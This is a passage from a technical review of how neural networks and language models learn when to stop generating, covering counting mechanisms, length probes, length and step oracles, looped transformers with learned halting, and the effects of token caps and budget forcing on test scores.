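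As soon as the strings got longer than that, the error rate rose towards 100%. But in copying and flipping, nearly all of the network's output was correct, and it just stopped too early. The reversed strings were wrong from the start. This may be because the first letter of a reversed string is the last letter of the input, so the length matters from the first step. The network may also have been too small, since the known hand-built solution for reversal needs two layers.

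In a variation on the experiment, every answer was followed by one c and then enough d's to make the whole output 70 tokens long. The end token now always belonged in the same place, and the c marked the end of the actual answer. The networks wrote the c too early on long inputs, just as they had previously written the end token too early. A network can therefore overfit to the length of any part of its output, not just the part before the end token, if that part always has a similar length in training.

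The networks also made errors on short inputs. In training, the padding was always 30 to 39 tokens long, but a ten-letter string needs 60 tokens of padding. The networks often copied such a string correctly and then ended the padding too soon, even though every training example was exactly 70 tokens long. This error became more common late in training.

Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end marker to test whether these networks could have continued correctly. They did not run the test, but Newman and colleagues' results with SCAN transformers show that it can work.

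### Stopping as entry into a region

These studies show that position affects a network's hidden states, but not how those states produce an ending at a particular step. Dräger worked out how they do so in networks that copy eight symbols two, three or four times. He trained five simple recurrent networks called tanh networks, each with 128 hidden values that the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. All five learned to end at the intended step on every new sequence.

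Let $h_t$ stand for the hidden state again, and let $z_{t,v}$ be the score of token $v$ at step $t$. The end-token margin is the end token's lead over its closest rival:

$$m_t = z_{t,\text{EOS}} - \max_{v \neq \text{EOS}} z_{t,v}.$$

The network writes symbols while the margin is zero or negative, and ends the output the first time it is positive. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden values, so the states with a positive margin fill a fixed region of the space of possible states. With no further input after the instruction, each state fully determines the next one through the update $F$. The number of steps left is therefore the time the state takes to enter that region:

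$$\tau(h) = \min\{u \geq 0 : m(F^u(h)) > 0\},$$

where $F^u$ means applying the update $u$ times. A state can thus settle when the output will end long before the margin gives any sign of it.

To isolate the timing signal, Dräger ran the same network on the same eight symbols with two different copy counts and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Both runs store the same symbols, so the difference reflects the count. At each step, the network's weights mix the components of this difference, and tanh then scales each component by a factor between 0 and 1. To test how much these factors matter, Dräger recalculated the output with different ones. The calculated output never matched the real one without scaling, but it matched 86% of the time with the average factors for the same step in other sequences. The timing therefore depends on a pattern of scaling that is much the same whatever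 the symbols are.

### A shared code for the steps remaining

Suppose that $n$ copies remain at the start of the current one, and that the network has already written $p$ of its eight symbols. The number of steps left is then

$$\tau = 8n - p.$$

A network instructed to make four copies has 16 steps left after its second copy, as does a network instructed to make three copies after its first. Dräger found that the hidden states in two such cases nearly coincide. On average, they are about a sixth as far apart as states that differ by one copy. The networks had mostly discarded the original instruction and kept only the amount of work left.

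After subtracting the effect of the symbol being written, Dräger could estimate the number of steps remaining from only two directions in the space of hidden states. The estimates explained between 73% and 98% of the variation in that number, depending on the network.

But a researcher may be able to read a signal that the network doesn't use, so Dräger changed the hidden state and observed the effect. He used 256 sequences to fit a transformation that turns a state with $n$ copies left into the matching state with $n-1$ copies left. He then applied it once to each new sequence, at the boundary between two copies, and let the unmodified network continue. In 94.4% of cases, the network wrote every remaining symbol correctly and ended exactly one copy early.

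A cruder version added the same average shift to the state regardless of the symbols and still worked 72.8% of the time, so most of the change doesn't depend on the symbols. When Dräger fitted the transformation to mismatched pairs of states, no output was fully correct, and the network copied symbols at about chance accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the code controls when these networks stop. It doesn't show that they contain a separate counter, because the transformation acts on the whole hidden state. Since there were always eight symbols, the experiment also can't distinguish a single countdown from two counters, one for copies and one for symbols.

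Training can also produce other solutions. Dräger trained five more networks on one to six copies, and four learned the task. Two of those used the same kind of code throughout, while the other two kept clear traces of the original instruction at high copy counts.

Other recurrent networks may count in a similar way. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that receive a number of items and must respond the same number of times. In some, the evidence favours a program that counts up during the items and back down during the responses. In others, the hidden states are equally consistent with a program that keeps separate counts of items and responses. The two programs are hard to tell apart because the number of responses left is the difference between the two counts.

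### Phase alignment in a linear state space model

Dräger also trained five linear state space models on the copying task. Their update is like the tanh network's but without the squashing function, so it can only rotate and rescale the existing hidden values. The 128 hidden values form 64 pairs. Each pair behaves like a clock hand that turns by its own fixed angle at every step while its length changes by a fixed factor.

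The copying instruction sets the starting position of each hand. If two runs differ only in their copy count, then after $u$ steps the difference between them in pair $q$ is

$$\rho_q^u\, r_q \begin{pmatrix} \cos(\phi_q + u\omega_q) \\ \sin(\phi_q + u\omega_q) \end{pmatrix},$$

where $r_q$ and $\phi_q$ are its starting length and angle, $\omega_q$ is the turn per step, and $\rho_q$ is the change in length per step. The output layer adds up the effects of all 64 pairs on the end token's lead over the other tokens. While the model is copying, these effects largely cancel. Near the correct endpoint they line up, and the end token wins.

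Two clock hands give a simpler picture. One goes round every 6 steps and the other every 10. If they ever point straight up together, they do so again only every 30 steps, and their starting positions determine which steps those are. With 64 hands, a model can arrange for them to align strongly at one chosen step and very little before it.

Dräger tested this by rotating each hand by a different random angle without changing its length. The models still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly, but they ended at the right step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of runs. When he rotated all the hands by the same angle, which preserves their positions relative to each other, the models ended at the right step in 27% to 32% of runs. So the relative positions are necessary but not sufficient, because the output layer also responds to the direction the hands point.

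The number of copies is unusually easy to control in these models. For each model, Dräger found one direction in the space of hidden states that controlled it. Adding more or less of this direction at the start of the output produced any number of copies from one to five, with the whole output correct in 91% to 97% of cases. Training had covered only two to four copies, and the method stopped working at six.

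### From small networks to large language models

Small networks are useful for studying this because the correct endpoint is known and a researcher can alter any part of the hidden state. Experiments on them show that ordinary next-token training can produce a timing signal many steps before the output ends, but large language models may well use a different mechanism. Dräger's networks did not receive their own output as input, whereas a language model receives every token it generates. A transformer can also attend to its instructions as it generates, so it doesn't have to carry a count forward.

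In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen found a mechanism of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a set length and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When they replaced some of the model's hidden values for the length instruction with values from a prompt for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length.

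Researchers traced the effect to three attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. These heads compare the current position with the target length, and their combined output grows as the position nears the target. The heads also work when the prompt only implies a length. For example, after two strings of equal length, the model tends to end a third at about the same point. Changing the hidden values at the ends of the first two strings changes where the third one ends.

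The geometry of these representations matches what *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) reports in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model can continue text with a fixed line width, starting a new line whenever the next word won't fit. It does this by comparing the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines. When the researchers replaced its internal character count with a different one, its prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

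Both studies therefore show that large models use internal measures of length to end a sentence, a string or a line. The prompt gives or implies the target length in these cases, but an ordinary answer has no such target.

### Estimates of how much is left to write

The hidden states of large models contain information about the length of ordinary answers. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicted the length of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The predictions were better for larger models within the same family. When asked directly, the models estimated the length of their responses poorly.

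Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used linear probes to estimate the number of tokens remaining at every point in an answer. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on up to seven sets of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, always guessing the same number gave an average error of 70 tokens. Predicting the total length at the end of the prompt and counting down from there reduced the error to 44, and making a new prediction from the hidden state at each token reduced it to 37. The hidden states must therefore gain information about the remaining length during the answer. This was clear in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt set.

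No probe could predict an answer's length exactly, because the length varies when the model answers the same question again. When the researchers sampled ten answers to the same maths problem, the lengths typically differed from the median by about 30 tokens.

It matters that these probes estimate the number of tokens remaining, because a model can represent how many tokens it has written without representing how many are left. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the second layer of several models tracks the number written so far very closely, but a transformer needs position information anyway.

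In one result from Merzouk and colleagues, a model seems to change its estimate of how much it has left to write. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the remaining length predicted by the probe rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable points elsewhere, it fell by about one token. However, the probe may just have learned to associate "Wait" with longer answers, and the experiment can't rule this out.

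It is less clear whether models use such estimates to decide when to stop. Merzouk and colleagues shifted Llama's hidden states along the probe's direction in one layer, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. The same method did not work reliably in two earlier layers. The researchers didn't test random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the length estimate.

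Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) did something similar with reasoning models in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*. They trained a probe to estimate how far a model was through its reasoning trace, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and then shifted the hidden state towards the end. On one counting problem, the model finished its reasoning correctly in 806 tokens with the shift, but was still reasoning after 2,048 without it. However, they applied the shift in the final layer, just before the model scores the next token, so it may have favoured concluding words directly, without affecting any estimate of progress that the model itself uses.

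Merzouk and colleagues trained some of their probes on prompts that asked a model to count up or down to a given number, which fixes the length of the answer. In all 22 tests on ordinary questions, those probes did worse than always guessing the typical remaining length. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the equivalent guess in 10 of 18 tests on the counting tasks. Probes trained on answers of a fixed length may therefore be of little use for answers whose length is open.

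Even for ordinary questions, Merzouk and colleagues trained their probes only on answers that ended by themselves. They discarded every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this removed almost none of the answers to school maths questions, but 31% to 37.5% of the answers to a set of harder reasoning problems. Many of the discarded answers were probably just long, but any that would never have ended were discarded too.

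## Scoring at the correct length

Merzouk and colleagues set the stopping problem aside by discarding answers that never end. A more common method is to use a length oracle, which ends each answer at the correct length. An ordinary score counts an answer as wrong whether the error is in its content, its endpoint or both. The oracle removes endpoint errors, so the remaining errors should be in the content.

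Suppose a model gets the content right on 95% of problems and stops in the right place on 60%. If the two are independent, it gets both right on 57% of problems. An ordinary test gives the model 57%, and a test with a length oracle gives it 95%. If they are not independent, the ordinary score can be anywhere from 55% to 60%, depending on how often both errors fall on the same problem. In general,

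$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{content right}) \times P(\text{stop right} \mid \text{content right}).$$

Oracle accuracy estimates the first factor by taking the stopping point from the correct answer. Policy accuracy uses the model's own stopping rule instead, and measures the whole product.

### Forcing the output to the right length

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the SCAN robot commands in *Generalization without Systematicity* and used a length oracle to find out why recurrent networks did badly on the longer ones. If the networks' only problem was ending too early, giving them the correct length would fix it.

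With the oracle, the LSTM design that did best across all the experiments improved from 13.8% to 23.6%. The best design for this test, a smaller recurrent network called a GRU, improved from 20.8% to 60.2%. Any output that was right without the oracle is also right with it, so dividing the first score by the second gives the second factor in the formula. The LSTM stopped correctly on 58% of the commands whose actions it could get right, and the GRU on only 35%. The GRU was therefore much better at content but worse at stopping. Its content still got worse with length, falling from 96% correct at 24 actions to 23% at 48.

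However, oracle accuracy can overstate what a model has learned about content when the correct length reveals part of the answer. In SCAN, "jump", "jump twice" and "jump thrice" require one, two and three jumps. A network that ignored the second word and kept jumping until the software stopped it at the correct length would get all three commands right. Something similar may have helped the networks that Newman and colleagues trained without an end token, which completed some long "thrice" commands by repeating their last few actions.

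### Scoring only what comes before the end token

Another method is to let the model end its own output and check only what it has written by then. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Dagan and colleagues, 2019) did this with a task based on lookup tables, each of which turns any three-digit binary string into another. The input gives a starting string and a list of tables, and the network must apply the tables in order and write the resulting string after each one. Training used up to four tables, and the tests used five to nine.

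One network used a new attention mechanism designed for longer inputs. On the basic task, everything it generated before the end token was correct, but it often stopped too soon. It could usually continue for a couple of steps past the training limit.

The researchers also tried two harder versions of the task, one with irrelevant tables at the start and one with the input in reverse order. Accuracy on complete outputs was at most 40% with one more table than in training, and at most 5% with two more. The score for the part before the end token was good on the first version but much weaker on the second. The main fault on the first version was therefore stopping early, while on the second the network also got the content wrong.

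This method scores only the items the model writes, so its bias differs from that of the length oracle. If an answer should have ten items and the model stops after six, the score does not cover the last four. A model could get full marks by writing one correct item and stopping. A length oracle makes the model write all ten, but it may put the network in states that training did not prepare it for, like the length attractors in SCAN. The oracle can therefore understate or overstate how well the model handles content.

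### The target length in translation

Parallel translation systems save time by predicting all the tokens at once, so they must set the length first instead of relying on an end token. *Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that starts with a row of blanks, whose number fixes the length of the translation. The model fills in every blank, then erases the tokens with the lowest predicted probabilities and predicts them again, for a set number of rounds.

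During training, non-autoregressive translation systems usually take the length from the human translation, as *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021) explains. In actual use there is no human translation, so the model has to predict the length, as *Step-unrolled Denoising Autoencoders for Text Generation* (2021) notes. Ghazvininejad and colleagues added a special token to the input and trained the model to predict the length from it. Their system translated each sentence at the five most probable lengths and kept the version with the highest average log-probability per token. *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation with Latent Alignments* (2020) avoids a separate length prediction by determining the length from an alignment between the two sentences, although the basic method can't produce a translation longer than the source.

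Researchers can measure how much errors in predicted length lower a model's score by supplying the true length at test time. In *Deterministic Non-Autoregressive Neural Sequence Modeling by Iterative Refinement* (2018), this raised translation scores by only 0.6 to 1.1 BLEU, even though the system's length predictor was exactly right just 16% of the time and within five tokens 83% of the time. Length errors probably have so little effect because a sentence has good translations of several lengths, and BLEU gives partial credit. In SCAN, by contrast, one missing action makes the whole output wrong.

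The length of the human translation doesn't necessarily give the best score. In their translation experiment, Newman and colleagues instead chose the nearby length with the highest BLEU, which added 0.5 to 1.2 points even on sentences no longer than those in training. Part of that gain may come from choosing the endpoint by its score rather than from correcting a real stopping error.

### The number of steps in a looped model

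When a network learns to carry out an algorithm, researchers can supply the number of steps rather than the length of the output. Fan and colleagues did this for looped transformers that learned addition, copying and other simple problems. Their training data included the number of loops for each problem but not the intermediate results. For a problem of length $n$, they ran $n$ loops and compared the final output with the correct answer.

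The training problems had up to 19 digits or symbols. Each problem trained the model to be right after as many loops as the problem's length, so a problem of length 12 trained it to be right after 12 loops. Because every loop uses the same layers, this encourages the model to learn a single step that it can repeat as many times as needed.

The main results all used a step-count oracle, which ran the model for the prescribed number of loops at test time. On parity, where the model must determine whether a binary string has an odd or even number of 1s, accuracy was near perfect beyond 40 digits. Accuracy on addition and copying was near perfect at ten digits past the training limit.

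This oracle requires less information than the one in SCAN. The number of loops depends only on the length of the input, so ordinary software could calculate it without seeing the answer. But someone has to know the formula, and most questions don't have one. Even for addition, the formula gives a number of loops that is always enough but not always the smallest. Adding 1000 and 0111 produces no carries, so one loop is enough, while adding 1011 and 0110 takes four.

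Fan and colleagues also tested a rule that doesn't need the formula. Their maximum-confidence rule runs the model for $T_{\max}$ loops, looks at the answer it would give after each one, and picks the loop where the model gives its own answer the highest probability:

$$\hat t = \arg\min_{1 \le t \le T_{\max}} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p_t\bigl(\hat y_i^{(t)} \mid x_i\bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $\hat y_i^{(t)}$ is the model's answer to it after $t$ loops, and $B$ is the number of problems considered together. The rule saves no computation, because the model has to run every loop before one is chosen. The researchers note that a model could instead stop as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

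With $B = 1$, the rule picks a stopping point for each problem separately, as a deployed model would. When $B$ is the whole test set of problems of one length, the rule picks a single stopping point for all of them. This never uses the correct answers, but it averages out errors in confidence across thousands of problems that all need the same number of loops, which a model answering a single question can't do.

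With pooling, the rule picked loops at which accuracy was close to 100% on every task. Without it, the rule did almost as well on addition, copying, multiplication and Unique Set (listing the different symbols in a sequence). On these tasks, the models tended to keep the right answer once they reached it. The rule did worse on parity and on counting the 1s in a string, where the models' answers kept changing.

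### Oracle and policy accuracy in looped transformers

Kuo and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the choice of loop. They trained looped transformers on problems of length 1 to 19 and tested them at lengths 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60. Their oracle checks the answer after every loop from 1 to $n+2$ and counts the problem as solved if any of those answers is right:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{oracle}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le K \le n+2} \text{acc}\bigl(\hat y_K(x), y\bigr)\right],$$

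where $\hat y_K(x)$ is the model's answer after $K$ loops and $y$ is the correct one. The oracle picks only the number of loops. The model still has to put the end token in the right place.

They compared four ways of setting the number of loops in training:

- A fixed schedule always uses 20 loops.
- A length-matched schedule uses $n$ loops for a problem of length $n$.
- A randomized schedule picks a number between $n-5$ and $n+5$, with a maximum of 20.
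- RL-Halting learns which numbers of loops to use.

When policy accuracy was measured, the model trained with the fixed schedule ran 20 loops, and the models trained with the length-matched and randomized schedules ran $n$ loops. RL-Halting ran the number of loops to which it assigned the highest probability, up to 30.

The tasks were binary addition, copying, Unique Set and Dyck-1, which uses nested brackets of a single type. The table gives average accuracy on the longer problems. The last column is the standard deviation of oracle accuracy across training runs, in percentage points.

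| Task | Loops in training | Oracle accuracy | Policy accuracy | Gap | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| | $n$ | 22.1% | 14.3% | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| | $n \pm 5$ | 30.9% | 29.6% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| | RL-Halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Dyck-1 | 20 | 84.6% | 51.8% | 32.8 | 23.8 |
| | $n$ | 66.6% | 34.2% | 32.4 | 33.3 |
| | $n \pm 5$ | 88.2% | 85.4% | 2.8 | 18.7 |
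| | RL-Halting | 97.5% | 93.2% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Unique Set | 20 | 66.1% | 24.4% | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| | $n$ | 78.5% | 64.5% | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| | $n \pm 5$ | 73.2% | 68.8% | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| | RL-Halting | 82.8% | 77.5% | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Copy | 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| | $n$ | 68.7% | 43.8% | 24.9 | 13.2 |
| | $n \pm 5$ | 55.9% | 54.4% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| | RL-Halting | 43.2% | 41.3% | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Scoring with the oracle can change which method looks better. On addition, the fixed schedule beats the randomized one by 3 points with the oracle but trails it by 12 without the oracle. On Copy, the length-matched schedule has the highest oracle accuracy, but the randomized schedule has the highest policy accuracy.

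The gap is only a rough measure of how badly a model picks its stopping point. The oracle searches up to $n+2$ loops, while RL-Halting can pick up to 30. For problems of length 20 or 25, RL-Halting may pick a loop that the oracle never checked. For problems of length 60, the oracle can use twice as many loops as RL-Halting. Kuo and colleagues also averaged each accuracy over whichever training runs were available for it, and these were not always the same for both.

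### Why matching loops to length is unstable

With the length-matched schedule, some models continued to work far beyond the training limit while others failed soon after it, even when they were equally accurate on the training lengths. The differences persisted when Kuo and colleagues gave every run the same starting weights, and also when they gave every run the same data in the same order.

They trace the instability to the perfect correlation between length and loop count in training. The answer to a 12-digit problem is checked only after 12 loops, so the model can learn a computation that is right at loop 12 but would be wrong at loop 11 or 13. Many computations pass this check, but only some work on longer problems. Small differences in starting weights or data can determine which one a model learns.

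The randomized schedule breaks the correlation, because the model may have to solve the same 12-digit problem in anywhere from 7 to 17 loops. On addition, this reduced the variation between runs from 9.9 to 5.9 points and doubled policy accuracy. The model's answers also changed less from one loop to the next, so the exact stopping point mattered less. A wider range of $n \pm 10$ also reduced variation but gave lower accuracy than $n \pm 5$. Varying the fixed schedule by up to five loops left average oracle accuracy at 34.2% and reduced variation from 7.4 to 4.7 points.

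Kuo and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Training adjusts the model in the direction that reduces the loss, called the gradient (strictly, its negative). Let $G_k$ be the gradient when training checks the answer after $k$ loops, and split it into a part that all nearby loop counts share and a part specific to $k$:

$$G_k = \bar G + \xi_k.$$

Averaging over $m$ loop counts keeps the shared part $\bar G$ but makes the specific parts partly cancel. If each specific part has a squared size of at most $B^2$, and any two overlap by at most $\rho B^2$, the squared size of what remains is at most

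$$B^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With 11 loop counts and no overlap, this is one eleventh of the original limit. By this argument, training runs might become more alike, but the direction they share does not necessarily lead to a computation that works on longer problems.

They tested the explanation by removing the randomness. At each update, they averaged the loss over all the loop counts in the $n \pm 5$ range instead of picking one. The variation on addition fell further, to 3.9 points, and the gap between oracle and policy accuracy stayed at about 1.3 points. Checking several nearby loop counts is therefore enough to stabilize training, whether or not they are chosen at random. But averaging was slightly less accurate, with a policy accuracy of 26.2% compared with 29.6% for the randomized schedule.

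### How RL-Halting learns a schedule

RL-Halting replaces the hand-chosen range with a small trained layer called a halting head. After each loop $t$, the head averages the model's hidden states across the sequence and turns the average into a stopping probability $r_t$. These stopping probabilities determine $\pi(t \mid x)$, the probability of stopping at exactly loop $t$, just as a text model's stopping probabilities determine the probability of each output length. Any remaining probability goes to the last loop, which is the 20th in training.

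For each training problem, the software draws a loop count $\tau$ from this distribution and calculates the loss on the model's answer at that loop. The loss trains the transformer in the usual way. The halting head learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which its reward $R$ is the negative of the loss. Its update is

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(\tau \mid x),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the head's weights and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. A loop count that does better than this average becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. The head's updates don't alter the transformer directly, but they affect which loops the transformer trains on.

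Training also gives the head a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Without the bonus, the head chose almost the same small number of loops every time, and oracle accuracy on addition was 12.5%. With a bonus of the right size, accuracy was 45.0%, and with one a hundred times larger it was 31.4%. Accuracy was 26.3% when training allowed at most 5 loops and 48.7% when it allowed 10, which was slightly better than with the standard limit of 20.

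On addition, Dyck-1 and Unique Set, RL-Halting had the highest oracle accuracy, the highest policy accuracy and the least variation between runs. The head learned to assign more probability to higher loop counts for longer additions, without concentrating it on a single count. RL-Halting doesn't save computation in training, because the model has to run all 20 loops to produce the full distribution.

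On Copy, RL-Halting varied by only 2.7 points between runs, but its policy accuracy was 41.3%, worse than both the length-matched and the randomized schedules. The gap was just 1.9 points, so choosing a better loop would hardly have helped. Training reliably produced a computation that copied poorly at longer lengths. The reward can't prevent this because it depends only on problems of fewer than 20 symbols, and a computation can do well on those even if it fails on longer ones.

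### When oracle scoring is legitimate

Oracle scoring helps identify what to fix. In SCAN, it suggested that the transformers failed mainly at stopping. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, attributed this failure mainly to absolute positions, which number the tokens from the start of the sequence. A transformer trained on outputs of up to 30 actions was given no examples of an action at position 31. The researchers replaced absolute positions with relative positions, which represent the distance between tokens.

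Their transformers learned to predict the end token and had no oracle at test time, so in this case the diagnosis led to a fix that worked under ordinary scoring. When training included outputs of 27 actions or more, the network with relative positions got at least 94% of the longer commands right at every cutoff, while the same network with absolute positions got at most 36% right.

The repair worked less well at the standard cutoff of 22 actions, where accuracy was 20%. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the missing command patterns, such as "around ... thrice". Newman and colleagues' transformer had scored 53% at the same cutoff with a length oracle. But a known length reveals how many repetitions to write, so that score may understate the problem with content. Csordás and colleagues included the earlier oracle scores for reference and warned that they were not comparable with scores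 from models that stop by themselves.

An oracle that picks the best of many loops also gives the model many chances to be right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that alternated between "yes" and "no" would have an oracle accuracy of 100% even though it would be useless. The risk is much smaller when the answer is a long sequence that has to match exactly, because a model is unlikely to produce the right one by luck.

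People can get the oracle accuracy in practice only if they have the same information as the oracle. For copying, anyone can count the input symbols and run that many loops, but counting the actions that a SCAN command calls for requires interpreting most of the command, which is the task the network was supposed to learn.

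## Fixed budgets for tokens and steps

The developer sets a token or step budget in advance, so unlike a length oracle, it needs no information about the correct answer. The model usually ends its own output before reaching a generous budget, but a tight budget determines when the model stops, and a test score then depends on the budget as well as the model.

### What a token cap does to a test score

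In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured this effect with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set. Verma changed only the cap on new tokens, keeping the prompts, decoding and scoring the same.

| Cap (tokens) | Outputs cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
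| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Someone who tested the model only with a 256-token cap would conclude that it fails about half of these problems. Raising the cap to 512 tokens increases accuracy by 40 points, and raising it to 1,024 adds only another 1.14.

It is tempting to correct for truncation by looking only at the outputs that finished. Let $L$ be the length an output would reach without interruption, and let $B$ be the cap. Then

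$$P(\text{correct}) = P(L \le B)\,P(\text{correct} \mid L \le B) + P(L > B)\,P(\text{correct} \mid L > B).$$

With a cap of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of outputs finished, but 51.55% were correct. At least 10.75% of outputs therefore hit the cap and still counted as correct, probably because the model had already given its answer.

A cap cuts off the longest outputs, which tend to come from harder problems or wordier models. If two models would solve the same problems without a cap, a tight cap favours the one that writes less. A change in training that only shortens outputs can therefore look like an improvement in ability.

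The same cap can affect a model differently depending on its settings. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and limited total output to 256 tokens, the reasoning trace used all of them, so the model never reached its answer. Accuracy was 8.4%.

Verma recommends reporting four things about length with every score: the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of outputs that reached the cap, and the conditions under which the software stops. The share that reached the cap is the quickest check. If it is large, the remedy is to raise the cap and repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the model. McFadyen and colleagues' results with much larger token limits suggest that the problem also affects tests of the strongest models.

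### What a higher cap costs

A higher cap doesn't necessarily mean much longer outputs. In a second series of runs, Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and the average length rose only from 290.4 to 293.3. The average number of tokens generated under a cap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(L, B)] = \sum_{t=0}^{B-1} P(L > t),$$

so raising the cap by one token adds only $P(L > B)$, the share of outputs that would otherwise be cut off. When that share is 0.2%, extra room costs very little on average.

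The extra room didn't help either. None of the 1,319 answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. But below the plateau, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 on a sample of 512 problems corrected 197 answers and turned no right answers wrong.

The average doesn't show whether a few outputs were very long. An extra 2.9 tokens per problem comes to about 3,800 tokens over the whole test, and two or three outputs that kept running could account for all of it. Verma didn't measure the tail of the length distribution, which matters more for models whose reasoning traces often fail to close.

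### One budget for easy and hard questions

Suppose a model has to answer 100 questions, of which 80 are easy and need 300 tokens each, and 20 are hard and need 3,000 each. If every question got exactly what it needed, the total would be 84,000 tokens. The table shows what happens when every question gets the same budget.

| Budget per question | Questions finished | Total tokens if every question uses the full budget | Total tokens if the model stops when it finishes |
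|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 | 84,000 |

The third column applies to systems that always use the full budget, such as a looped model with a fixed number of steps or a diffusion language model that fills an output of preset size. With a budget of 3,000, the model finishes every question, but 72% of the tokens go to easy questions it has already answered. With a budget of 1,000, it uses more tokens than the ideal total, finishes no more questions than with 300, and wastes tokens on both easy and hard questions. If the spread of difficulty were more realistic, almost any single budget would waste tokens on some questions and cut off others.

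The fourth column shows why developers often set a high cap and leave it there. This wastes no tokens as long as the end token stops the model when its answer is finished. If the model failed to stop on one in ten of the easy questions, or eight in all, it would add 21,600 tokens at the highest cap, raising the total by about a quarter.

Verma suggests starting with a low cap and raising it for selected questions, but did not test this. In the example, running every question with a cap of 300 and then restarting the 20 unfinished ones with a cap of 3,000 would take 90,000 tokens, only 7% more than the ideal. This method also relies on the model to end its easy answers, because otherwise the questions that need a higher cap can't be identified.

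### Budget forcing

A plain cap can leave a reasoning model with no answer at all. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, avoid this by controlling when the closing tag appears. Their method, budget forcing, can impose a maximum or a minimum:

1. The model writes its reasoning trace as usual, while the software counts the tokens.
2. If the trace reaches the maximum, the software inserts the closing tag, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers with what it has.
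3. If the model tries to close the trace before the minimum, the software blocks the closing tag, appends the word "Wait", and lets the model continue.
4. Otherwise, the model's own closing tag ends the trace.

For example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there, but the software added "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and answered three.

The researchers made their model, s1-32B, by training an existing model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Their main test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary school students. s1-32B solved 50% of the problems without intervention and 57% when the software blocked up to six of its attempts to stop. By then the gains had levelled off, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

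On 30 problems, the rise from 50% to 57% is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. Differences this small are uncertain. When the researchers compared two versions of the model that differed by one problem on this test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points. The evidence for choosing "Wait" is equally weak. After two blocked attempts to stop, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word all gave 50%.

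The researchers also tried stating the limit in the prompt, which worked poorly. With a limit in tokens, the model kept within it in only two of five test runs. With a limit on reasoning steps, it wrote longer steps when allowed fewer and shorter steps when allowed more, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. Verma found something similar in Qwen3-8B, which used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, while accuracy barely changed.

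### How much of the gain comes from the cap

Under budget forcing, accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of this rise comes from the maximum token limit. Over most of that range, the limit cuts the model off before it would have stopped on its own. Raising the limit reduces this loss, so accuracy can rise without ever exceeding the model's accuracy without a limit.

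To test this, Wu applied progressively lower caps to four models on AIME24. Accuracy fell with the cap in all of them, including two that had no training on long reasoning traces. The models with short outputs began to lose correct answers when the cap was about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1-32B could still give some correct answers with a third of its usual output, so it had evidently done enough work on those problems long before it would normally have stopped.

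Adding "Wait" to extend a model's reasoning gave inconsistent results. The accuracy of s1-32B rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because its answer to one problem kept changing. Of two other problems, it solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. In repeated runs, a different reasoning model's accuracy stayed at 77.8% whether "Wait" was added once, twice or not at all. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time after a second "Wait". Wu points out that the method can't guarantee an improvement unless an oracle determines when to stop adding the word.

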